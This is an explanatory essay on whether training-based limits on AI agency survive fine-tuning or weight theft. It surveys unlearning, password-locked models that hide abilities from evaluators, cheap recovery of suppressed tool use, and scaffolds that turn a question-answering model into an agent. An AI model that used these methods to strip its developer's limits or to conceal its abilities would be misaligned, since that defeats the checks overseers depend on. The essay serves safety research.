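# Do limits on AI agency built in by training survive fine-tuning and weight theft?

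## What is a training-based limit on agency, and what would make it durable?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its abilities depend almost entirely on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who holds the weights can run, copy and change the model. Agency (or agentic ability) is the ability to pursue a task over many steps by planning, calling tools such as a web search or an email account, and reacting to the results. Some developers don't want a model to have full agency, because a model that acts can go wrong in ways that a model that only answers cannot. They can restrict the software around the model, or train the model so that it does not act as an agent or does so only within bounds. Such training produces a trained-in limit, which is a restriction on what a model can or will do that comes from its training and is stored in its weights.

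A training-based limit is durable to the extent that it survives attempts to remove it by someone who has the model's weights. That person may have downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone, or stolen weights that the developer meant to keep private. Either way, they can train the model further. With enough money they could even train a new model from scratch, so no limit is absolute, but some cost more to remove or avoid than others.

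### One assistant, from pretraining to scaffold

Suppose a company builds a research assistant to answer users' questions about topics such as malaria vaccines. The company does not want it to carry out tasks by itself. The assistant should explain how to search a trial registry, how to compare the results and how to write to the investigators, but the user should do these things.

The company starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of general text. Much of that text shows people making plans, writing software and correcting their mistakes. During post-training, the later stages that shape behaviour and skills, the company rewards clear and accurate answers. A company that wanted an agent would also have the model practise long tasks with tools then.

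A trained model only produces text. To make it act, someone has to write a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to run in. The scaffold reads the model's output, executes any tool requests, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. The scaffold is ordinary code and isn't stored in the weights. A limit built in by training can therefore only affect whether the model, inside that loop, produces sensible requests, detects that a search has failed and keeps going until the task is done.

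Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data than the original training used. It can change all the weights, or it can leave them alone and train a small add-on. In low-rank adaptation, a common form of add-on, a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns stays fixed while the fine-tuner learns a correction to it:

*W′ = W + BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the correction has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The result is a small file, which its maker can pass on to anyone who has the same weights. Fine-tuning that aims to undo a limit is one kind of tampering, a term that covers any change to a model's weights or internal activity for that purpose.

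### Four ways to build in the limit

The company can get the behaviour it wants in at least four ways. A user who asks the assistant to search the registry may get much the same reply from all four versions, even though their weights differ a great deal.

The easiest way to limit agency through training is to skip agentic training. The assistant is then never taught to work through a loop of tool calls, but it still has many of the necessary abilities from pretraining. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that, with the right scaffold, even a language model without any post-training can be used to pursue goals. The scaffold states a goal in the input, and the model outputs a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. This doesn't establish how good an agent the model would be.

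Alternatively, the company can give the assistant full agentic training (perhaps because it also sells an agent) and then train it to decline agentic tasks. The weights then still contain the full ability, along with a learned habit of refusing to use it. The available evidence on how deeply such training changes a model concerns refusals of harmful requests, and nobody should assume without a test that it applies to agency, but it is not encouraging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AI, cites one group of researchers who describe fine-tuning as a shallow wrapper around abilities the model already had, and another who found that most of the effect of refusal training comes from changing the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reply.

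The company could go further and try to remove the ability through unlearning, which is training that aims to remove a particular ability or body of knowledge from a finished model. Many unlearning methods work on the model's outputs, so at best they would produce a model whose outputs match those of a model that never had the ability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether matching those outputs would be enough to remove the ability.

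They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both languages. The measure of mismatch was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]*

where *P(y)* is the probability that the oracle gives to the next token *y* and *Q(y)* the probability that the other model gives to it. The divergence is zero only if the two agree everywhere, and in the experiment it fell close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Korean text for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model picked the language up again quickly, and the oracle learned it slowly. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned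 to imitate the same oracle, was about as slow as the oracle itself. The researchers saw the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

The fast learner and the slow ones behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, so the difference in learning speed must come from what their weights had retained. A suppressed ability is one that is absent from behaviour but can be recovered with a little training. Korean and long division are not agency, and only a direct experiment can show whether tool use comes back as readily. But even one counterexample is enough to show that observing a model's behaviour cannot establish that an ability has left its weights.

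The remaining option, which the oracle illustrates, is to keep the relevant data out of training from the start. The weights then contain nothing learned from that data, and anyone who wants the ability has to teach it to the model. Shah and colleagues note that someone has to classify every piece of training data, which is expensive and will likely involve errors. Separating Korean from English is easy, but it is harder to decide what to discard to keep out agency. Logs of AI agents using tools would certainly have to go, but bug reports, laboratory protocols and many novels also show someone pursuing a goal step by step, and an assistant trained without any of them might not be useful.

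Lee and colleagues found an approximation to filtering that takes less computation. They made a model unlearn the ability, damaged a copy of it by adding random noise to the weights, and repaired the copy by training it on the undamaged model's outputs. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method took 60–80% as much computation as the retraining. A developer may therefore have to repeat much of the original training before an ability is really gone.

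### Scientist AI, or withholding agency by design

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design that deliberately leaves out agentic training. It is the fullest proposal of its kind. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a review of methods for making AI safe, covers only Scientist AI under "safety by design", explaining that its authors knew of no more holistic framework.

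Bengio and colleagues want to limit agency to avoid losing control of AI. They argue that rewarding an AI for results tends to produce unintended goals, including self-preservation, and that training it to imitate people passes on human goals too. They divide agency into three components: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They think a system needs all three to pose these dangers. Their design keeps the intelligence, narrows the affordances to giving probabilities, and aims to eliminate goal-directedness.

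The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain a fixed body of data and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

*P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)*

The last term favours short theories, halving with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. An inference machine then takes a question *X* and a candidate answer *Y*, and uses those theories to estimate the probability of *Y* given *X*. It keeps no memory between questions, and its training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues also expect the preference for short theories to work against hidden agendas, since ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 2¹⁰ (1,024) times less probable at the outset.

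Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the company's research assistant, if built this way, would still only answer questions if someone stole its weights. They write that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent, for instance for military or economic purposes, by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the observations that follow from each action. They add that a user might do this inadvertently. They propose to protect against this with a guardrail (another instance of the Scientist AI, which blocks answers whose estimated probability of harm is too high), security around the system, and law, and they stress that technical solutions alone are not enough.

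This conversion involves no fine-tuning or other change to the developer's weights. The scaffold supplies the goal, the memory and the actions. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines can leave out the guardrail, because it is a separate check.

A formal version followed in 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, place whatever agency the system needs in scaffold code that people can audit, and prove a bound on the risk that the predictor itself turns out dangerous:

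*probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the training objective about equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because the training never selects a predictor for the consequences of its predictions. Fine-tuning the predictor to succeed at tasks does select for those consequences, so the argument for a small *C* no longer applies. They set aside deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds, and they state that their guarantees do not preclude using the predictor as part of an agentic system. LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, repeats both exclusions in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026),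 and names agentic extensions as a direction of current research.

Some readers doubt that the line between predictor and agent is sharp. Under the forum post that summarises *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter gave the example of a program that classifies chess moves by quality, which becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves", with no change to the model. Someone replied with a more modest claim, that a dangerous agent is more likely to emerge the more the training signal depends on outcomes and the longer the period over which it measures them. This seems a decent answer to the worry that agency will arise by accident, but the chess objection still applies when a person has the weights and wants an agent.

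### What the developer loses with the weights

As long as the company runs the assistant on its own computers and serves it over the internet, it can back up the trained-in limit with other safeguards. Shah and colleagues describe several, though their topic is misuse of dangerous capabilities rather than agency as such. The company can run classifiers on users' requests, the model's replies, or the model's internal activity. It can also cut off a conversation, switch the user to a weaker model, check identities, and reserve some abilities for vetted customers. A user could still write a scaffold around the model's answers, but the company would see the queries and could close the account. With these safeguards available, even a weak trained-in limit may be worth having.

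Some developers offer an intermediate form of access, letting customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its weights. The developer can inspect the training data that customers submit, but Shah and colleagues warn that even datasets that look benign can remove safeguards.

Once the weights are on someone else's machines, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use, vet its users or shut it off. The new holder can discard any filter that came with the model, and a developer who published the weights cannot recall them. All that remains is what training put into the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly considers misuse in general harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Because fine-tuning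 easily removes current safeguards, Shah and colleagues recommend that developers who want an upper bound on a model's risk test a version without safeguards that suppress its abilities.

### Restoration cost and creation cost

When, then, has an ability really gone? Shah and colleagues propose what they call the gold standard: restoring the ability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. They wrote this about dangerous capabilities, but nothing in the definition prevents one from applying it to agency. It also lends itself to a ratio:

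*ρ = restoration cost / creation cost*

Restoring a restricted ability takes data, computation, skill and time. The ratio ρ divides these resources by those needed to bring a comparable model that never had the ability to the same level of performance. A ρ close to 0 means that the limit was superficial, while a ρ of 1 meets the standard for durability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs $200,000 to teach a version of the research assistant with no agentic training to complete 60% of a set of long research tasks. A second version had that ability and was then trained to decline the tasks. Bringing it back to 60% takes $400 of fine-tuning, so its ρ is 0.002. A third version went through unlearning, and bringing it back to 60% costs $10,000, so its ρ is 0.05. The version without agentic training has a ρ of 1 by definition, because it is the baseline for comparison.

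Suppose that two years later someone publishes good training data for agents, so that teaching the untrained version costs only $5,000. Its ρ is still 1, but its limit now stops far fewer people. The version that declines still costs $400 to restore, so its ρ rises from 0.002 to 0.08, a fortyfold increase that makes nobody safer. The ratio measures how thoroughly a developer removed an ability, but only the absolute cost shows whom the limit will stop. This matters for Scientist AI, and for any model whose developers skipped agentic training, because such models pass the DeepMind standard automatically, however cheap it is to turn them into agents.

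Tamper-resistant training aims to raise ρ above 1 by making a limit expensive to remove for someone who holds the weights. Even then, that person could train another model of similar general ability instead, if one is available. The cost of doing so caps the protection that any one developer can offer.

Shah and colleagues add that partial progress also has value, because making an ability harder to restore reduces risk, particularly for models that people can use only through a developer's interface. The benefit is smaller with open weights, because the first person to restore the ability can publish the result, perhaps as a small add-on, for everyone else to download.

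Measurements of how much fine-tuning it takes to restore what training removed are also upper bounds, because a better attack might need less. Lee and colleagues ran their fine-tuning at several learning rates (the learning rate sets how strongly each training step changes the weights) and reported, for each number of steps, the run that recovered the most. This is the right method, but it finds only the most efficient attack among those they tried. Shah and colleagues concede that, in testing for dangerous capabilities, there is no clear point at which one has tried hard enough.

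## How little fine-tuning restores an agentic ability that training suppressed?

The most direct evidence on how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a suppressed agentic ability comes from a model whose training unintentionally suppressed its tool use. Goedel-Prover-V2 is an open-weight model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. They made a second version by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, again using only Lean. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* that the model had almost stopped calling tools, even when instructed to.

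They measured the loss with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that gives a model a request and descriptions of some functions, such as a weather service or a file system, and checks whether the model writes the right call. On the questions that the benchmark's makers wrote themselves, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 89.4% to 4.6% after training on the 1.8 million mathematics examples.

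Chung and colleagues then fine-tuned the specialised model on 100 examples of tool use, all from Lean. In each example, the model reads a theorem, queries a search tool for Lean's library of known results, reads the output and writes a proof. None of the examples involved weather, files or any other tool in the benchmark. Accuracy on the benchmark rose to 83.8%. The version with reinforcement learning started a little higher, at 18.1%, and reached 85.8%.

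| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-32B | After mathematics training | + 100 examples | + 1,000 | + 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, makers' own questions | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| Function calls, questions from users | 81.9 | 6.1 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 70.3 |
| Making no call when no tool fits | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 |
| Tasks over several turns, basic set | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |

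The restored model also kept its skill at proving theorems. On ProofNet, a set of 186 undergraduate-level problems, it solved 48 with up to 32 attempts at each, up from 40. Of those 48 proofs, 36 used at least one theorem that the model had never written without the search tool, so it was using the search results. On an easier set of olympiad-style problems, its score fell from 84.0% to 82.0%.

Before this, Chung and colleagues had tried blending the weights of Goedel-Prover-V2 and Qwen3-32B in various proportions, which requires no training. As the share of Qwen3-32B rose, tool calls returned but theorem proving got worse, and no blend did both well.

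### Suppressed or erased?

Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematics training suppressed tool use without erasing it. They give three reasons, and these are not equally strong.

They argue, first, that if the ability had been erased, recovering more of it should take more data, yet 100 examples restored it about as well as 18,000. To keep the total amount of training similar, they went through the 100 examples 128 times, the 1,000 examples 32 times and the 18,000 examples once. The comparison therefore shows that a small variety of examples is enough, but it doesn't show what would happen with less training. Learning curves also often flatten even when a model learns something new. Still, a model that sees the same 100 examples 128 times could easily memorise them, and it is hard to see how memorised searches for theorems would help it query a weather service unless most of the skill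 was already there.

The second reason is this transfer to other tools. The formats also differ, though a little less than Chung and colleagues claim. The training calls used XML-style tags and the benchmark uses JSON, a common notation for structured data, but their instructions asked for a JSON object inside the tags, so the model did practise JSON. In one category of the benchmark, the model must pick the right function out of several. Accuracy there rose from 9.0% to 92.5%, even though the Lean examples only ever offered one tool. This seems to me the best evidence in the study, because the model can hardly have learned to choose between tools from those examples.

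The third reason comes from the blended models. With a modest share of Qwen3-32B, a model mentioned tools in its reasoning but could not yet produce a working call. Chung and colleagues read this as leftover awareness of tools, but every blend contains some of Qwen3-32B's own weights, so the awareness may have come from there. Other work does support the more general point that a model can know which tool to use without being able to write a valid call. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of a model that never called tools, using a component trained jointly on that model and another. The model named the correct tool in 6.8% of cases, up from zero, but in 48 runs it never produced the required format.

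Chung and colleagues did not give the same 100 examples to a comparable model that had never learned to use tools. Without that control, we know how much training restores the ability but not how much creates it, so we can't calculate ρ, the ratio of the first amount to the second. There is separate evidence on how fast a model with no agentic training would learn.

### What did not come back

Besides calling functions correctly, an agent has to know when not to call one, and the restored model did badly at this. On questions where none of the available tools was useful, it scored 21.7%, compared with 95.8% for the specialised model. But a model that almost never calls tools, like the specialised one, will pass nearly every such test, so Qwen3-32B, which scored 80.0%, is a fairer comparison. Chung and colleagues suspect that the restored model learned to call a tool whenever it saw one, because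 all 100 training examples included a call. They suggest adding examples in which the model should not call a tool, but they did not test this.

The results on longer tasks matter more for the question of agency, and the study discusses them much less. Part of the benchmark requires the model to work through a task over several turns. On the basic version, Qwen3-32B scored 63.5% and the specialised model scored zero. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples raised the score only to 17.5%. With 1,000 examples it was 27.5%, less than half of the original, but with 18,000 it was only 9.5%, and in a further run with 120,000 it was 2.0%. Tests of whether the model could store and retrieve information during a task showed a similar pattern.

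The mathematics training may have done lasting damage to the ability to carry out long tasks. Or the ability may have survived, and searches for theorems were the wrong examples to bring it back, which would explain why adding more of them eventually made performance worse. Someone trying to build an agent would presumably use more varied examples, and could well do better than 27.5%. Until someone tries, the study is evidence that a little fine-tuning can restore single function calls, but we don't know how much it would take to restore the rest of agency.

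### The cost in computation and data

The published training settings are enough to work out roughly how much computation the restoration took. The model went through 100 examples 128 times, in batches of 256, and each example could be at most 16,384 tokens long:

*examples processed = 100 × 128 = 12,800*

*updates to the weights = 12,800 / 256 = 50*

*tokens ≤ 12,800 × 16,384 ≈ 210 million*

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With 32 billion parameters, this gives

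*operations ≤ 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (2.1 × 10⁸) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹*

This is an upper limit, because most examples were probably shorter than the maximum. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), pretraining used about 36 trillion tokens. That is about 170,000 times as many as in fine-tuning. By the same rule, pretraining took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Chung and colleagues used 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, around 40% of its rated peak, the run would have needed at most about 28 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would have cost less than $100. Their set-up was probably slower, because it kept part of the training state off the chips to save memory, but a hobbyist could afford even several times this amount.

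The comparison with pretraining gives a sense of scale, but it does not measure ρ, because the pretraining compute produced everything Qwen3-32B can do, and tool use is a small part of that.

Besides computation, the fine-tuning required good examples, which were hard to get because Qwen3-32B could search but wrote Lean proofs that compiled less than 1% of the time, while Goedel-Prover-V2 could write proofs but didn't search. Chung and colleagues had Qwen3-32B do the searching on roughly 250,000 problems, discarded its proofs, and had Goedel-Prover-V2 write new ones from the search results. They kept the 18,000 examples in which the proof compiled and used a retrieved theorem, then chose the 100 from these, favoring varied queries and several searches. At that yield, and assuming one attempt per problem, even an unselected set of 100 would require about 1,400 problems. Most of this effort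 went into getting good proofs, though, and someone who only wanted to restore the tool calls could have skipped that part.

### Wrappers and passwords

The idea that fine-tuning hides abilities without removing them predates this study. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested it on models small enough to examine internally. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often certain letters appear in a string, with many questions about the letter *a* and very few about *b*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*.

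At least with the gentler training settings, the model kept counting *a* and added one, instead of learning to count *b*. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If *f* is the original ability and *g* the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes *g(f(x))*, and *f* is still intact. They could read the number of *a*s from the model's intermediate layers, and when they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the model went back to outputting that number.

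They also trained models in the reverse direction to see how quickly the old ability returned. Recovery took 100 to 1,000 training steps when pretraining had covered both letters well, and about 3,000 when it had not. A comparison model that had only ever learned to count the other letter needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Measured in steps, ρ was therefore between 0.02 and 0.67. An ability can survive fine-tuning and still take a fair amount of training to recover.

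Another experiment by Jain and colleagues is closer to a trained-in limit, because they removed an ability deliberately. They took small language models that wrote children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. The most thorough method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. (The 12% presumably reflects classifier errors or occasional twists written by chance.) They then trained all the models to write twists. After 30 steps, the two models that had undergone the most thorough removal were at 44% and 56%, while the control was at 31%. The control took 300 steps to reach 44% and had caught up by 3,000. Restoring the ability therefore took perhaps a tenth as many steps as teaching it from scratch, though this estimate rests on only a few measurements.

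Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) moved to larger models and more useful abilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They tested whether fine-tuning would reveal an ability that a model was hiding from its evaluators. They trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Unlike in most experiments on suppressed abilities, researchers can enter the password to confirm that the ability is still there, and measure exactly how much of it an attack without the password recovers.

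The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and covered programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and multiple-choice exams. None involved an agent working with tools. For tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because such short answers carry little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in the others, even when each subject had its own password. Chung and colleagues later saw a similar effect with tools, where examples from one narrow area restored tool calls in many areas.

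Because a lock added by fine-tuning might be shallow, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained some very small models from scratch with the lock in place. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

### Skills that return slowly

Some lost skills do not come back after 50 updates. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that forget some skills while learning others. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on five kinds of task, including web-style search, online shopping and household chores in a simulated home, and saved copies along the way. In the search run, the final copy solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553 were each solved by at least three of the 100 saved copies. Some of that difference may be luck, since a question that only three copies in 100 get right is not one that any of them had mastered,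 but the gap appeared in all five kinds of task.

To recover the lost skills, Bian and colleagues trained the best copy further with the earlier copies as teachers, using only problems on which a teacher did better. Average accuracy on search tasks rose by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and success in the simulated home rose from 88.5% to 91.0%. These tasks take multiple steps, so they are closer to agency than single function calls are. But the study doesn't show that agentic skills are easy to restore, because the recovery was partial and came with new losses. In one run examined more closely, the model regained 60 questions out of 2,000 and lost 45 that it had previously answered. The method also depends on the earlier copies, which a developer has but a thief or a downloader usually would not.

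Work on forgotten facts may explain why an almost total collapse would be easier to undo than a scattering of small losses. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, proposed that when a model performs worse after new training, it often still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out a mechanism. They trained a small model on invented biographies and then on new ones whose answers resembled only some of the old answers. Recall of the old facts whose answers did not resemble the new ones collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly and permanently declined.

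In a simplified version of the model, the collapse follows from an equation for how the internal representation *h* of an old fact changes during training:

*dh/dt ≈ −α × δ*

Here *α* measures how much the representations of different facts have in common, and *δ* is the average error signal from the new facts. Both are the same for every old fact, so all the old facts shift in the same direction. This hides them but preserves their positions relative to one another, so reversing the shift restores them all. Smaller changes that differ from fact to fact add up over time and cause the lasting decline. Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update.

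This might also apply to Goedel-Prover-V2, but that is a conjecture, because Palit and colleagues tested facts and not skills. The model's 1.8 million training examples all called for the same kind of answer, which might have shifted every reply towards Lean proofs and away from tool calls, and 50 updates might have been enough to reverse that shift. The way Bian and colleagues' agents forgot problems would then be more like the slow, item-by-item decline, and the poor scores on longer tasks might be too.

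### Would a deliberate limit last longer?

Goedel-Prover-V2's developers never trained it to avoid tools, but only trained it heavily on something else. A company that wanted to limit agency would train against tool calls directly and check that they had stopped, and one might expect the result to hold up better.

The deliberate cases give little support for that. Jain and colleagues removed plot twists on purpose, Greenblatt and colleagues locked abilities on purpose, and Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model until its outputs matched those of a model that had never learned Korean. All of these abilities came back quickly. None of them was agency, but it would be odd if intent mattered for tool use when it mattered so little for programming or Korean. A thorough breakdown in behaviour is also weak evidence that an ability will be hard to restore. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026)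 found that training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read could wreck them as agents, with defended models running out of time on 99% of tasks, against 13% for undefended ones. Goedel-Prover-V2 shows that such a loss can be shallow.

The clearest evidence on how to change the weights so that a deliberate limit lasts longer comes from Lee and colleagues' experiments with ordinary unlearning methods and no ideal model to imitate. They used each of three methods to suppress either Korean or multiplication and division, and the models relearned quickly. Then they trained fresh networks, starting from random weights, to copy the suppressed models' outputs. The copies relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. How well this worked depended on the quality of the original suppression. In arithmetic, the method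 that was worst at separating wanted skills from unwanted ones also gave the least durable copy. This could be a serious problem for limiting agency, because agency is much harder to separate from useful reasoning than multiplication is from addition.

A developer could also make restoration harder by keeping the unrestricted version of the model secret. Chung and colleagues used the intact parent model to produce their examples. Someone with the parent's weights can even undo some accidental damage without training. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, compared fine-tuned models with their originals, kept the large, structured part of the change in the weights and discarded the rest as noise. On average, this repaired about 81% of the damage to unrelated abilities, while the models kept 97% of their performance on the task they had been fine-tuned for. The tests covered knowledge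 and reasoning, not agency. The method would probably do little to remove a deliberate limit, since the limit would be part of the structured change it preserves, and anyone with the original weights could just run the original.

But keeping the parent model secret gives only limited protection, because the fine-tuning examples can come from elsewhere. Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked programming and mathematics abilities with demonstrations written by GPT-4, which came from a different company than the models they had locked. Many capable agents are now available, and any of them could supply examples of ordinary tool use.

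The quality of demonstrations seems to matter. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered less performance when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, however many they used. Without demonstrations, they relied on reinforcement learning, which worked well for programming but poorly for mathematics when the locked model almost never produced a correct solution. A limit might therefore last longer for agentic abilities that no available model or person can demonstrate, provided that the restricted model also fails so consistently that there is no success to reinforce. This would protect only the most advanced skills, not everyday ones.

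The remaining possibility is tamper-resistant training. Greenblatt and colleagues say a developer determined to hide an ability might use it, but they did not test it. The developers of Goedel-Prover-V2 had no reason to try it. The recoveries described here that took little fine-tuning were all in models whose developers had not defended them against retraining.

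## Can a model never trained as an agent be turned into one?

If a developer skips agentic training, the weights hold no suppressed ability for fine-tuning to restore. Anyone who wants an agent has to create the ability, and how much work that takes depends on how much of it the model picked up in pretraining. Until recently, it was hard to measure how much a model had picked up, because a base model (a pretrained model before any post-training) only continues text, while the usual scaffolds require a model that follows instructions, takes turns and writes tool calls in a fixed format. *APTBench* (2025) still called it infeasible to run base models through real tasks from start to finish, and offered multiple-choice and text-completion questions instead.

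A year later, some of the same researchers found a way to run a base model as an agent without changing its weights. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents each task as a document for the model to continue. The model writes reasoning and a command, the software runs the command and adds its output to the document, and the model continues from there. The first three steps come from a post-trained agent's attempt at the same task, so that the base model has a pattern to follow. Qin and colleagues checked that these steps did not reveal the solution, although the steps might open a relevant file. The software also gives a hint the first time a model repeats itself or tries to submit its work without editing anything. Each run stops after at most 30 steps.

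### Before the first agentic example

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model must find the fault and edit the code so that the project's tests pass. The most informative results come from a model that Qin and colleagues trained themselves, because they know what data it was trained on at each stage. The first two stages used general text, then questions with answers and examples of following instructions, but no records of agents at work. After the second stage, the model solved an average of 10.15% of the tasks in a single attempt.

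By then the model had mostly learned the form of tool use. The software could parse 99% of its turns, and 97% of its tool calls were valid, but only 36% of its runs ended with a usable change to the code. In the third stage, Qin and colleagues added records of agents at work. The share of runs with a usable change rose to 64%, and the success rate rose to 27.30%. Two further stages, with more such records and longer documents, raised the success rate to 30.65%.

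So a model that nobody had trained as an agent could already do about a tenth of these tasks. This figure may be too high because the three borrowed steps help. When Qin and colleagues left them out for two other base models, success on a sample of 100 tasks fell from 33% to 24% and from 42% to 28%, and the second-stage model may have depended on them even more. The figure may also be too low, because 30 steps is a tight limit and this model had trained only on documents of up to 8,000 tokens, which is short for such work. The third stage extended the documents to 32,000 tokens at the same time as it introduced the agent records, so the longer documents may account for some of the jump to 27%.

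Qin and colleagues also tested six open-weight base models from other developers. With the same scaffold, these solved between 7% and 38% of the tasks. Developers can include agent records in a base model's pretraining data, as Qin and colleagues did, and the stronger models here may well have been trained on some, so their higher scores don't establish that agency arose from ordinary text.

The format of the document made a surprising difference. Qwen3.5-35B, one of the two strongest base models, solved 33% of the sample when the document mixed ordinary headings with tagged commands, but only 4% when everything had to be in JSON. A developer who tested it only in JSON would have concluded that it had almost no agency.

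Post-training mostly seems to add persistence and reliability. Qin and colleagues compared two of the base models with their developers' post-trained versions:

| Share of runs (%) | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
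| Explicitly handed in the work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The comparison isn't controlled, because the post-trained versions ran in an ordinary scaffold without borrowed steps. But the largest differences are in what a model does after something goes wrong and whether it finishes. The base models usually ran tests but often did nothing useful when one failed.

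Another study, *Before They Can Solve* (October 2026), is more pessimistic about base models. It assumes that they cannot yet reliably complete a whole task, so it gives them the record of a successful run up to the decisive step and tests them only on that step. The two studies are compatible, because the base version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 56% of the 500 tasks at least once in eight attempts but only 13% (67 tasks) in all eight. That already makes it a usable agent for someone who can check the results and discard the failures, but not for someone who needs every attempt to work.

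### What the scaffold supplies

Why can a model that only continues text, or only answers questions, act at all? Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, write an agent's behaviour in a form that makes this easy to see:

*aₜ ~ π(aₜ | p, o₀, a₀, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)*

Here *p* is the task, *o* is what the agent observes and *a* is what it does. At each step *t*, the model *π* produces the next action given the task and everything that has happened so far. The model is the same function at every step, and only the history the scaffold feeds it grows.

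The research assistant is meant to explain how to search a trial registry but leave the searching to its user. Suppose someone with its weights writes a short program that sends it this question: "A researcher wants to contact everyone running a malaria vaccine trial. What is the first thing to do?" The assistant answers, as it should, that the researcher should search the registry, and suggests search terms. The program runs the search and sends back the results with the question of what to do next. After forty questions, the program has sent the emails, although the assistant has only answered questions and its weights are unchanged.

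To block this by training, the company would have to make the answers useless as instructions, which would also make them useless to the human user. It could train the assistant to refuse when the input looks like the history of an automated task, but fine-tuning tends to remove ordinary refusals like this one.

Acting well is harder, because small errors add up over a long run. If 97% of a model's tool calls are valid and the errors are independent, the chance of 30 valid calls in a row is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better, so the base models' weak recovery from errors matters a lot.

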